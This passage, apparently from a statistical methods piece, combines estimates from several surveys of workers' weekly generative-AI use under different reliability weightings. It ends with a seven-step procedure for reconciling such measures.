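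| | Equal reliability | Worker surveys more reliable | Worker surveys share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of RPS | 25% | 39% | 27% |
| Weight of Census household survey | 25% | 39% | 27% |
| Weight of Hartley and colleagues | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Weight of BTOS | 25% | 4% | 33% |
| **Combined estimate** | **32.2%** | **34.4%** | **32.1%** |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |

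Allowing for a shared error raises the weight of the BTOS from 4 to 33 percent and nearly triples the standard error of the result. The BTOS is no more reliable than before, but it gains weight because it is the only source that doesn't share the error.

The result also depends on the assumed 65 percent. Varying that share from 50 to 80 percent gives combined estimates of 30 to 35 percent across the three sets. A reasonable summary is that about a third of workers used generative AI in a given week. The upper part of the range is more likely, because the BTOS probably misses informal use. But the range reflects only the choice of weights and of one conversion. Taking two standard errors either side of the third estimate would give a wider range, from 25 to 39 percent.

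The highest and lowest aligned rates still differ by 9.5 points, and this difference is unexplained. About 5 of those points separate the RPS from the survey by Hartley and colleagues, which are both online surveys of workers. The conversion may explain this gap. If people who told Hartley and colleagues that they used AI meant that they used it every week, the right figure is 36 percent and the gap nearly vanishes. The other 4 or so points separate the Hartley survey from the BTOS and depend on the 65 percent figure.

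Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, cautions that a comparison must allow for random error before treating a difference as a sign of bias. With the second set of standard errors, random error could easily produce differences as large as those in the table. This is only weak evidence that the measures agree, because the standard errors are assumed, and larger ones would make almost any set of figures look consistent.

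Balancing can't correct an omission that every source shares, such as AI built into software that neither workers nor the firms' respondents recognize. It would also mislead if applied to growth after May 2026, because averaging a fall in the RPS with a rise in the BTOS would give close to no change, which neither survey found. Until someone explains the August drop, it is better to publish the two trends separately.

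### A procedure to repeat

1. Write down the target quantity in full: who counts, what kind of AI, how recent the use must be, and when. Drop any measure that no defensible conversion can turn into that quantity.
2. Convert the remaining figures one difference at a time, and record the size and source of every adjustment. Mark the ones that are judgments.
3. For each measure, list the main bias and its likely direction. Group measures that share respondents, wording, a classifier or a customer base.
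4. Test the relations that must hold. If one fails, check coverage and timing before blaming either source, and work out how wrong each source would have to be.
5. Compare growth only within an unbroken series. Use the logit scale for adoption rates, and repeat the calculation with a lower ceiling.
6. Combine the aligned estimates under at least three sets of reliabilities, including one in which the grouped measures share an error. If any two estimates move in opposite directions for no known reason, don't combine their growth.
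7. Publish the range, the aligned estimates behind it and the remaining gap. Name the one new piece of data that would reduce the gap most. For the estimate above, it is the share of staff who use AI at firms that report using it, which the Census Bureau could obtain by surveying both the managers and the workers of the same firms.
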